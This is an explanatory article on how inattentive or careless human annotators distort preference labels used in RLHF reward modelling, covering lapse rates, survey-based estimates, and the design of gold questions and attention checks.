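# Annotator lapses and inattention in learning rewards from human judgments

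## Preference labels, reward models and inattentive annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems using people's judgments of their outputs. Developers use it for goals that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a tidy backflip by a simulated robot. They pay annotators to compare pairs of outputs and pick the better one in each pair. Each recorded choice is a preference label. The developers use many of these labels to fit a reward model, which scores outputs, and then train the AI system to produce outputs with high scores.

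All of this assumes that the annotators looked at what they were comparing. People who make hundreds of comparisons get tired, bored or impatient, and occasionally someone picks an answer without having read either output. The resulting label has the same form as any other. This problem is well known in other fields. Psychophysicists, who measure how perception depends on physical stimuli, have to allow for observers who blink at the wrong moment, and survey researchers call it careless responding when people answer without reading or thinking about the items.

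### From the screen to the policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons. Contractors watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. They could also mark the clips as equally good or as impossible to compare, and the researchers discarded pairs marked impossible to compare. The contractors received a task description of one or two sentences, took three to five seconds per answer on average, and went through several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used the same scheme to turn OpenAI's language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows written instructions. Forty contractors ranked several answers to the same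 prompt.

Annotators still work with a simple interface. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use memory, participants saw a query with two responses, A and B, side by side. They chose one of five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better", and could add a note. Much of that detail is usually lost before training, leaving a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes early work that collected answers on an eight-point scale and still reduced them to a binary signal for the reward model.

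The reward model is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer on top that produces a single number, the score r. Training adjusts the model to make this loss small, on average over all the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. A label adds about 0.02 to the loss if the model scores the chosen output 4 points above the rejected one, and about 4 if the model scores it 4 points below. So the labels that contradict the reward model most strongly have the largest effect on it, whatever the reason for the contradiction.

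The last step trains the policy, the system that produces the outputs. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm (PPO in Ouyang and colleagues' work) shifts the policy toward answers that score higher. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score, with strength τ, for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model is accurate only for outputs similar to those it was trained on.

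*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the preference labels without a separate reward model. The best policy under that penalty determines the reward, which equals τ (β in the paper) times the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under that policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO substitutes this expression for r in the loss above. In both methods, a careless click adds one term to this loss.

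### The Bradley–Terry model

That loss rests on an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supposes that every output has a true reward and that the chance of choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Call this difference the reward gap, Δ. Then

P(annotator chooses A over B) = σ(Δ), where Δ = reward of A − reward of B.

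For a gap of 0, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, and a gap of 4 gives 1/(1 + 0.018) = 0.98. The rewards have no natural zero, since adding the same amount to both outputs' rewards doesn't change the probability. Christiano and colleagues compare them to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

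*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains the formula with a model in which an annotator perceives each output's worth with some random error and picks the output that seems better. If the errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of Bradley–Terry. The randomness is therefore part of the judgment itself. It can change the choice between two similar outputs, but it rarely reverses the choice when the difference is large.

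Annotators also differ in how reliably they pick the better output. A common extension multiplies the gap Δ by an annotator sensitivity β, so the probability becomes σ(βΔ). An annotator with a very high β always picks the better output, and one with β = 0 chooses at random.

### Four reasons for a misleading label

Suppose a user asks how to stop a wooden door from sticking in summer. Response A is two sentences long and advises finding where the door rubs, then planing that edge. Response B is four paragraphs long. It explains how damp air swells wood and adds advice to check the hinges first and seal the bare edge afterwards. A hundred annotators compare the two, and 75 choose B. A Bradley–Terry model fit to these labels alone gives B a reward 1.1 higher than A's, because σ(1.1) is about 0.75. At least four different situations would produce the same count.

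The split may reflect a close call. In that case, all hundred annotators read both responses and want the same thing from them, and B is better by just that 1.1. Twenty-five labels favor the worse response, but they don't need fixing, because the reward model learns the size of the gap from the split. Deleting the minority labels as errors would make B look far better than it is. Close calls are common. Lambert, for example, reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT offered him two answers with almost the same content.

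The annotators may instead want different things. Perhaps 75 of them have never held a plane and like having the problem explained, while the other 25 are handy and want to get on with it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one user prefers a detailed answer and another finds it too verbose, and *Diverging Preferences* (2024) lists format, personal taste and refusals to answer among the things annotators disagree about. None of these labels is wrong, but a gap of 1.1 describes neither group, and collecting more labels from the same mix of people will not change that. The developer has to decide whose reward to fit, or fit more than one. The standard Bradley–Terry model does not allow for this choice because, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out, it assumes a single reward function behind everyone's answers.

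Bias is another possibility. Perhaps the extra paragraphs do nothing for the user and the true gap is zero, but B's length and confident tone draw every reader toward it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several preference collections in which annotators tended to select the longer response. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a similar preference for assertive answers over factual ones, which they attribute to the difficulty of checking facts without outside help. Biased annotators do read the responses, but they lean the same way, so asking more of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Changing the instructions or the screen, or correcting for length when fitting the reward, might help.

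Finally, half of the annotators may not have read the responses. Suppose B is far better, because A leaves a bare edge that will absorb moisture and swell again. The 50 people who read both responses all choose B. The other 50 click at random, and 25 of them choose B by luck while 25 wrongly choose A. The fitted gap of 1.1 is then much too small. The developer needs to find the inattentive annotators and discount their answers, or else include the rate of such answers in the fitting procedure.

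So the same 75 votes can mean that B is slightly better, much better or no better, or that it suits some people and not others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that models that explain choices by noisy utilities, such as Bradley–Terry, do not separate a real but weak preference from no preference, or from variation that follows surface wording and the order of presentation. Differences in taste also make carelessness harder to detect. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, contrast preference labeling with image labeling, where each picture has a correct answer to check against. An annotator who chose A in the door example may have clicked without reading, or may have preferred A because they own a plane.

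### Why Bradley–Terry allows for close calls but not for lapses

The difference between a close call and a blind click shows up when the gap grows. These are the chances of choosing the worse output:

| Reward gap | Attentive annotator (Bradley–Terry, β = 1) | Annotator who is not looking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.0003 | 0.50 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of an error approaches zero as the reward gap between two answers widens. But an inattentive annotator errs half the time, however wide the gap. When such an annotator prefers a terrible answer to an excellent one, the model must either assign that choice a probability of about 1 in 3,000, at a gap of 8, or estimate a smaller gap. To account for this problem, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the annotator responds uniformly at random.

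Lowering the sensitivity β does not solve the problem. With β = 0.5, the error rate at a gap of 8 rises to 0.018, but it still approaches zero as the gap grows. Low sensitivity describes an annotator who looks at every comparison but has trouble telling the options apart. Liu and colleagues model this separately from lapses in commitment. In one model, the annotator switches between a committed state and random labeling. The other lowers sensitivity by multiplying the reward gap by a number between 0 and 1. The two models agree for an ideal annotator and for one who never tries, but differ in between.

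### Lapse, lapse rate and flip rate

A lapse is a response an annotator gives without regard to the content of the comparison. The term comes from psychophysics. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, give the example of an observer who blinks, misses the stimulus and has to guess. Clicking the left-hand button every time is also a lapse, although it isn't random. The lapse rate, λ, is the probability that a given response is a lapse, and 1 − λ is the annotator's attentiveness.

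Some poor responses fall outside this definition. A person who reads both outputs carefully, has no view about them and picks one to be polite has not lapsed. A tired annotator who still reads but judges by a different standard than in the morning has not lapsed either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) treats this kind of distortion as a bias arising from the rater's changing state. An observer can have trouble telling such responses from lapses, and fatigue may well lead the same person to produce both within an hour.

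The flip rate, ε, is the probability that a label is the reverse of what an attentive annotator would have given. If people guess at random when they lapse, half their guesses match the attentive answer on average, so a lapse rate of λ gives ε = λ/2. The same holds on average for someone who always clicks left, if the software randomly chooses which output goes on the left. Labels can also flip without a lapse, for example when an annotator reads both outputs, decides between them and hits the wrong key.

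Some publications report the share of trials on which the observer guesses, and others report the share of labels that are flipped. Confusing the two changes the number of bad labels by a factor of two. May and Solomon (2013), in *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, use λ for the guess rate. *Psychophysical measurements in children* follows the same convention, so an observer with a lapse rate of 5% is correct on 97.5% of even the easiest trials. Wichmann and Hill instead use λ for the gap between the best achievable performance and 100%, which is the flip rate when there are two options. Machine learning has the same ambiguity. Christiano and colleagues assume 10% random responses, which amounts to a flip rate of 5%. *B-Pref*, a benchmark with simulated annotators by Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), includes an annotator that reverses 10% of its labels (ε = 0.1), as many as a person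 who guessed on every fifth comparison would.

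## How annotators lose attention, and how often

Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators respond at random 10% of the time. The accuracy of this assumption depends on how many annotators stop reading and what they do instead, since not all of them choose at random. Survey researchers have studied both questions, mostly with questionnaires. There is less evidence from preference labels.

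### Clicking without reading

In *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026) describe three patterns of careless questionnaire responses: answering at random, giving the same answer to every item (straightlining), and overusing one response option without choosing it every time. Pairwise labels have close equivalents, the simplest of which is random clicking.

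A straightliner always chooses the same side. They look perfectly reliable if a comparison is repeated in the same layout, but perfectly unreliable if the software swaps the sides. On a five-point scale, they may click "about the same" every time. A developer who keeps only chosen and rejected outputs discards these answers, so these answers waste money but don't distort the reward. A mild preference for one side doesn't prove that someone is inattentive. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts an old experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

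Other annotators glance at the two responses and pick the longer one, or the one with bullet points. This is still a lapse, because they can see length and formatting without reading the text, but their labels look just like those of someone who reads both responses and prefers long answers. The labels are also very consistent, since the annotator picks the same response again whichever side it is on and agrees with every colleague who uses the same shortcut.

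Finally, annotators lose attention over time. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) cites studies in which people answered faster and varied their answers less as a long questionnaire went on. In preference data, this would put more of the bad labels late in a session. Shuffling the comparisons spreads these labels across every kind of comparison, but if all the coding questions come last, the reward gaps between coding answers shrink the most.

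The table shows how often each annotator would choose the same output both times if they saw a pair twice. The attentive annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1.

| Annotator | Same layout | Sides swapped | Effect on the fitted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | Gaps shrink |
| Always chooses left | 100% | 0% | Gaps shrink if the software randomizes sides; otherwise outputs shown on the left gain |
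| Always chooses the longer response | 100% | 100% | Longer outputs gain |
| Attentive, reward gap of 1 | 61% | 61% | None |
| Attentive, reward gap of 4 | 96% | 96% | None |

Random clicking adds symmetric noise, which shrinks the fitted reward gap between two responses but doesn't reverse it. If 90% of attentive annotators choose B over A and a fifth of all labels are random clicks, the fitted gap falls from 2.2 to 1.5. If the two responses are equally good, the fitted gap is still zero.

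Suppose the same fifth of labels comes from careless annotators who always pick the longer response. When two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the time (half of the attentive votes and all of the careless ones), and the reward model scores it 0.4 higher.

### How many people do it

Uglanova and colleagues collected published estimates of the share of careless respondents. Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) are websites where researchers pay people to do short tasks.

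| Setting | Careless respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Offline studies | 5–12% |
| Large-scale assessments | 6–10% |
| Online student samples | 10–16% |
| Prolific | 11–32% |
| MTurk | 55–80% |

Some of this spread must be real. Paid platforms attract people who only want the payment, and MTurk does badly by almost every measure. But the method of counting matters too. Uglanova and colleagues reanalyzed answers from 2,076 adults on four platforms, all of whom had filled in a 50-item personality questionnaire with five attention checks. If people who failed more than one check are counted as careless, the rate is 14% for MTurk and 3% for Prolific. A statistical model that infers carelessness from the pattern of answers gives 41–53% for MTurk and 5–12% for Prolific, depending on which personality trait the items measure. Nobody recorded who was really reading, so these data can't show which method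 is more accurate.

The cutoff for carelessness matters at least as much. About 9% of the whole sample failed more than one of the five checks, but 80% failed at least one and would have been classed as careless if a perfect score were required. One check involved recalling a color mentioned in the consent form, which a careful person could easily forget.

The estimate also depends on what is counted. The model classified each respondent separately on five traits. It classified 8% as careless on all five and 38% as careless on at least one, while the average for a single trait was about 20%. A lapse rate is a probability per response, so the 20% figure is the closest to it. Reading "10% of respondents are careless" as λ = 0.1 assumes that those respondents never read anything and that everyone else always does.

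None of the ranges in the table covers contracted annotators, whose rates could be lower or higher. Ertuna and colleagues link carelessness to long questionnaires, a lack of supervision and having little personal stake in the task. Contractors have a stake because they can lose the work. Screening may also help. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 202 people on Prolific took a short reading test, and 108 of them went on to rate 150 requests to a chatbot. Eight of the 108 (7%) failed at least one of three attention checks, which is below the usual range for Prolific. But annotation can be longer and harder than a survey, which may raise the rate. Ertuna and colleagues' survey took about 15 minutes, while Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged hundreds or thousands of pairs. Comparing two long answers is also harder than responding to a questionnaire item, which is usually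 one sentence.

The labels give a rough upper limit on how often annotators lapse. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the human labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public dataset, with the choices of eight high-scoring reward models. The label differed from the choices of all eight models in 7% of comparisons, and from those of at least five in another 19%. Three new annotators then reviewed 40 of the comparisons where the label differed from all eight. In the cases where most of these annotators also disagreed with the label, 64% of the labels were plain mistakes. In one, a user wanted date ideas other than board games, and the original annotator had preferred the reply that suggested board games again. The other cases involved matters of taste, different standards, or two bad answers.

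The eight models agreed on about 44% of all comparisons, and the human label contradicted them in 16% of those. If 64% of the contrary labels are mistakes, annotators mislabel about 10% of the pairs on which the models agree. If every mistake came from a lapse in which the annotator chose at random, the lapse rate λ would be about 0.2. The true rate is probably lower, since people also misread and hit the wrong key. The whole estimate rests on 40 examples. Christiano and colleagues' figure of 10% is well below 0.2.

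### How carelessness creates correlations

Ertuna and colleagues explain why careless answers can create a correlation between unrelated measures, as well as weaken real ones. Suppose a questionnaire measures two unrelated things, love of gardening and trust in dentists. Attentive people average 4 out of 5 on both, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Now add 10% of respondents who mark 3 for everything. Because they score below average on both scales, a correlation of 0.17 appears. Random answers have much the same effect on scales with many items, because they average out to about 3.

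The correlation weakens instead when careless and attentive respondents give the same average answer. If the true correlation between two traits is 0.5, and 10% of respondents answer at random with the same average and spread as everyone else, the measured correlation falls to 0.45. So the direction of the error depends on how the average careless answer compares with the average attentive one.

Ertuna and colleagues found signs of both dilution and bias among 1,112 Turkish students who filled in a 36-item scale about sustainable development. One extra item told them to mark "Neutral", and 126 students (11%) marked something else. This check would have missed a careless student who marked "Neutral" on every item. Removing the 126 made the correlations with related measures modestly stronger, so the careless answers had mostly diluted them. Careless students also gave different average answers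 from other students with the same underlying level of awareness, in a way that suggests they tended to agree with whatever the statement said. Six items on the scale are worded so that agreement means low awareness, and all six were among the ten items that carelessness affected most.

Uglanova and colleagues cite an analysis of published psychology studies in which a 14% rate of carelessness raised correlations by about 0.07, and a simulation in which a 5% rate was enough to reverse the sign of a correlation. But in another case they cite, comparisons of country averages stayed the same after researchers allowed for a 6% rate.

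Annotators comparing two responses have no statements to agree with, but favoring one side can have the same effect. Suppose annotators choose the more helpful response and then the more accurate one, and the two qualities are unrelated. If 10% of annotators click left both times, the two answers will correlate at 0.1. Randomizing the sides keeps the reward from favoring outputs on the left, but it doesn't remove this correlation, because both clicks still go to the same response. A developer might then think the two questions measure nearly the same thing and drop one.

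### Inattention or no settled opinion

People can also give unstable answers because they have no firm view. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such answers in two datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM. In most preference datasets, the same person rarely judges the same output twice, so the researchers used ratings from 0 to 100 instead of pairwise labels. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful each request was. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people in 75 countries chatted with language models and rated the replies on an unnumbered slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

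Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 20% of the pairs were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% were. In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the reply and the model were all identical. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference to report, and 14 as preferences made up on the spot.

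Someone who moved the slider without reading could easily have produced those three ratings of a greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks. All 100 annotators in PluriHarms had passed three such checks, each telling them to put the slider within a certain range. These checks exclude people who never read, but not people who occasionally stop paying attention. If the range covers a fifth of the scale, someone who lapses on one item in ten and then places the slider at random has a 78% chance of passing all three.

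PluriHarms allows a better test because it contains pairs of requests that ask for nearly the same thing in different words. In one pair, 5% of annotators rated two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives more than 30 points apart. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% did so. Random lapses should affect both pairs about equally. Attentive ratings of the Goldman Sachs questions lie near zero, so a random slider position would be more than 30 points away about two times in three, and lapses on roughly 4% of ratings would account for the 5%. At that rate, fewer than 8% of annotators would lapse on either reactor request, so lapses would explain at most a third of the inconsistency on that pair.

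The average rating also differed by 15 points between the two reactor requests, whereas random lapses would have affected both averages equally. Most of these annotators probably read the requests and reacted to the wording, or didn't know enough about reactors to see that the requests matched. This inference assumes that people lapse equally often on every item. If technical language makes them skim, inattention explains more of the difference.

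No such test is possible for the identical PRISM replies, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is an interpretation. The slider may explain some of the differences. Kirk and colleagues note that it is more demanding than a simple choice and adds noise to each person's ratings. They also asked people to rate up to four replies to an opening prompt, so a greeting's rating may have depended on how good the other replies were. Someone who rates two replies 80 and 60 one day and 60 and 40 the next has changed both ratings but would produce the same preference label.

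To measure how inconsistency affects the results, Ghafouri and colleagues defined it differently. They divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of an equally large random selection of that person's ratings. They report that removing annotators with high ratios flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests and moves mean ratings by over 13 points.

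Their appendix suggests smaller effects. The 13 points are the difference between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 verdicts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Any random half would also flip some close verdicts, but the simulation didn't include one for comparison.

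A high ratio is also weak evidence of inattention. Someone who moves the slider at random will get a ratio of about 1, but so will an attentive person who judges only how severe a request is and ignores its theme. The less consistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. But carelessness could produce the same pattern. Random ratings average 50, so careless raters will look lenient whenever attentive people average more than that, just as the students who mark 3 for everything distort a questionnaire.

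### Asking the same question twice

Repeated pairwise comparisons avoid the problems of the slider, but few studies report them. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 comparisons again without seeing their earlier answers. They chose the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had originally called one response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", though with so few comparisons that difference could be chance. Because the researchers distrusted the slight preferences, they tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

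An agreement rate of 68% has at least two explanations. Attentive annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model and pick the better response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4, will repeat their choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. So will annotators with completely firm opinions who lapse 40% of the time, because they are attentive on both occasions in 36% of cases and agree with themselves by chance in half of the other 64%. A lapse rate of 40% seems too high for this group, since the researchers had excluded 16% of the original judgments for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or odd behavior. But some mixture of lapses and close calls would fit equally well, and some people may have changed their minds in three days.

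People can be more consistent when the question is less personal. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. No rating changed by more than one point. Staying within one point is a looser standard than choosing the same side, because one point on a preference scale can separate "slightly better" from "about the same".

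Wu found that when annotators were shown the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, they failed to notice 91% of the time. Asking them to confirm an earlier choice is therefore no substitute for repeating the comparison. Repeating comparisons with an obvious answer would be more useful. At a reward gap of 8, attentive annotators repeat their choice more than 99% of the time, while those who lapse 40% of the time repeat theirs only 68% of the time.

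## Testing attention while labels are collected

During collection, an organizer can mix in comparisons that attentive people answer in a predictable way, and count how often each annotator gives the expected answer. Few researchers report doing this. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) reviews papers in which people evaluated long machine-written texts. Only 6% mention filtering the data with attention checks or something similar, and 22% mention any procedure to ensure annotation quality.

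### What an organizer can insert

The simplest attention check is an instructed item, which tells the annotator what to click. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hostility toward immigrants in German TikTok comments, included about ten instructed items among every hundred comments in a qualification test and three per hundred in the main round. Candidates had to get 80% of them right. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) used three in each batch of 30 posts and excluded the work of anyone who failed two. Instructed items are inexpensive, and the correct answer doesn't depend on taste. But annotators can easily spot them, and passing one shows at most that the annotator read the instruction. If there are two options, someone who clicks at random passes half of them on average.

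Gold questions look like ordinary work but have known answers. For *Play Favorites* (2025), researchers wrote outputs that deserved low ratings, removed annotators who repeatedly rated them too high, and had other people redo those annotators' work. Accuracy on these checks in the final dataset was over 97%, though removing the people who failed would by itself raise that figure.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes gold questions in Community Alignment, a preference dataset whose annotators chose among four responses. In one example, the prompt asks for an essay for a high school science project, and only one response is an essay. The other three are about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. These tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and each annotator had ten training tasks, so each person saw about one test, which is too few to judge individuals.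 The organizers judged annotators in groups of 500, and a group had to pass 85% of its tests before starting the real work. An annotator clicking at random would pick the relevant response a quarter of the time, so a group with an average lapse rate of 0.2 would just have met this standard.

Psychophysicists use catch trials, which are so easy that only a lapse should cause an error. Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, asked 70 children and 19 adults which of two patterns of dots was moving faster. One pattern always moved at 1.5 degrees per second. The other was usually only somewhat faster, but on 16 catch trials in each session it moved at 8 degrees per second. Because a guess is right half the time, the researchers doubled the error rate on these trials to estimate the lapse rate, λ. One error in 16 gives λ = 0.125.

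That estimate is coarse. An observer who lapses on 10% of trials has a 44% chance of making no errors in 16 catch trials, and one who lapses on 34% still has a 5% chance. Manning and colleagues also warn that a child may fail catch trials because they have forgotten how to respond or find the whole task too hard.

Finally, an organizer can repeat a comparison, ideally an obvious one with its sides swapped. Suppose an annotator lapses with probability λ = 0.4 and clicks left whenever they do. If the better output is on the left both times, they choose it both times and look consistent. If it moves to the right the second time, they choose it again only 60% of the time. Repeating a comparison, with or without the swap, doesn't detect someone who always picks the longer response, but a gold question with a short correct answer does. Organizers should therefore vary both the side and the length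 of the correct answers.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose an attentive annotator answers a gold question correctly 95% of the time. The remaining 5% allows for misreadings, slips of the finger and unusual tastes. An annotator with a lapse rate of 0.4 reads 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest, so they are right 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77% of the time. The organizer asks ten gold questions and requires at least nine correct answers. To get the chance of passing, add the chance of ten correct answers to the chance of exactly nine:

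Attentive: 0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.95⁹ × 0.05 = 0.599 + 0.315 = 0.914

λ = 0.4: 0.77¹⁰ + 10 × 0.77⁹ × 0.23 = 0.073 + 0.219 = 0.292

So 91% of attentive annotators pass, and so do 29% of those who lapse on two comparisons in five. The table shows the pass rates with more questions and the same 90% pass mark, including those for annotators who lapse on one comparison in ten.

| Gold questions | Pass mark | Attentive | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.4 |
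| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 91% | 76% | 29% |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 71% | 13% |
| 30 | 27 | 94% | 68% | 6% |
| 50 | 45 | 96% | 66% | 2% |

The ten-question test works less well than it seems when most annotators are attentive. If 100 of 1,000 annotators have a lapse rate of 0.4 and the other 900 are attentive, the test removes 71 of the 100 but also 78 attentive people, so just over half of those it removes were attentive. With fifty questions, it removes 98 of the 100 and only 34 attentive people.

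Adding more gold questions hardly helps to exclude annotators with a lapse rate of 0.1, because they answer 90.5% of them correctly, which is just above the pass mark. Raising the mark to 47 out of 50 would exclude 71% of these annotators, but also 24% of the attentive ones. A pass mark can remove the worst annotators, but occasional lapses will remain in the data.

Fifty gold questions are practical for a contractor who judges 500 comparisons, since they take up a tenth of the work, but not for someone who judges 50 in total, since they would take up all of it.

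### Paying for attention

Checks can also change how people work if their pay depends on the result. Liu and colleagues analyze this as a game between a company and an annotator. The company moves first, offering a contract with a base wage and a bonus if the annotator does well enough on n gold questions. The annotator then decides how attentive to be, weighing the expected pay against the effort. The company can't observe this decision, so it estimates the annotator's commitment, θ, as the value that makes their gold answers most probable, and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

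The commitment θ runs from 0 to 1. In the lapse model of Liu and colleagues, it is the attentiveness 1 − λ. If a fully attentive annotator would choose A with probability p, then

P(A over B) = θp + (1 − θ)/2

In the sensitivity model, θ takes the place of β. The theory covers both models, but easy gold questions are much better at detecting lapses than low sensitivity. At a reward gap of 1, an annotator with θ = 0.6 chooses the better output 64% of the time in the lapse model and 65% of the time in the sensitivity model. At a gap of 8, the figures are 80% and 99%. An annotator with low sensitivity will therefore pass a test of obvious comparisons.

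The main theorem concerns the value of extra gold questions. If the annotator's effort were fixed at a level that deserves the bonus, the chance of wrongly withholding it would fall exponentially with the number of questions. If ten questions left a chance of 1 in 10, a hundred would leave roughly 1 in 10 billion. But an annotator who knows about the test can relax a little once a longer test makes the bonus almost certain, and lose hardly any expected pay. They keep relaxing until their effort is close to the threshold, where luck still affects the result. A company that wants a certain level of effort therefore has to set the threshold close to that level.

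Liu and colleagues prove that the variance of the pass-or-fail result then shrinks only at the rate Θ(1/√(n log n)), where n is the number of questions. Θ means that some contract achieves this rate and that, in the worst case, no bonus contract that secures the desired effort can beat it. Going from 10 to 100 questions divides this quantity by about 4.5, and going from 100 to 1,000 divides it by another 3.9. In the model, the variance costs the company money because annotators dislike risk and want higher pay if the bonus is uncertain. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks at the same rate.

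Paying in proportion to the average result on the gold questions, with no threshold, reduces this loss faster, at a rate of 1/n. Liu and colleagues still prefer the bonus because it gives the company clearer control over how much effort annotators choose.

The theorem gives a rate without its constant, so an organizer can't use it to calculate how many gold questions are needed. It also assumes that annotators know the threshold and can adjust their effort to it, which is more plausible for a contractor who has worked on a project for months than for someone doing a ten-minute task. But even without careful calculation, some people will aim for 80% correct if that is what the bonus requires.

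### Gold questions against instructed items

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for gold questions from their theory. The answer should be highly certain, because if attentive people split evenly on a comparison, their answers can't be distinguished from guesses. The question should also have the same format as the others and come from the same kind of material, so that annotators treat it like the rest of their work.

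To find such questions, they use an existing reward model, which gives a probability p̂ that one response is better. They define certainty as 2 × |p̂ − 1/2|, which is 0 when p̂ is 1/2 and 1 when p̂ is 0 or 1, and take the comparisons with the highest values. They recommend a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, and suggest that experts review the candidates. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the recorded label on more than 90% of the comparisons in the top tenth by certainty.

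The expert review matters because the reward model may share the annotators' shortcuts. If it favors long responses, the longer response will be the right answer in many of the comparisons it is most certain about, and an annotator who always picks the longer one will pass the test.

They then compared gold questions with instructed items in an experiment on Prolific. Ninety people each judged nine pairs of chatbot responses and chose the safer one. Two of the nine pairs were tests. For 45 people, these were gold questions on which a reward model gave the better response a probability above 0.9999. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence, such as "This is an attention check question", and an instruction to select a particular response. Everyone knew in advance that they would earn a bonus, worth half the base pay, only if they passed the checks. The other seven pairs also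 had fairly clear answers, so the researchers could measure the quality of each person's work by their accuracy on those pairs.

| Type of test | Accuracy of those who passed both | Accuracy of those who failed at least one | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed items | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Gold questions separated good from poor work more sharply, as the theory predicts. But the advantage is only about 4 points, and each person answered only seven of the questions that measure accuracy. Even if half of each group had passed, chance would typically shift the advantage by 5 points or more. The experiment also doesn't show whether gold questions detect careless people better or make people more careful, since participants who knew to expect a hidden check had a reason to read everything.

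Attentive people can also fail instructed items. One of the two items told participants to select a response with tips for humiliating an ex on social media, although their task was to choose the safer response. Someone could read the whole item and decide to follow the task instead.

People who failed a gold question still got 81.1% of comparisons right. If attentive people get 95% of such comparisons right, that accuracy corresponds to a lapse rate of about 0.3, so discarding all the work of those who failed would throw away many good labels with the bad ones.

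### Lapses that checks miss

One candidate for the TikTok study passed the instructed items but hardly agreed with the other annotators about which comments portrayed immigrants negatively. Their average κ was 0.13, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The researchers excluded this person too. The candidate may have been clicking carelessly between checks, or may have read every comment and understood the question differently. Instructed items can't distinguish these two explanations, but gold questions about clearly negative comments might have done so.

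Failure rates also depend heavily on the check. In the survey behind *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, 4% of respondents failed one attention check, and 24% of those who reached a later check failed it. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) screened its crowdworkers, ran several pilots and paid a bonus for passing a check designed to be simple and visible, but only 24% passed. Before treating a failure rate as evidence about lapses, an organizer needs to know how often attentive people fail the same check.

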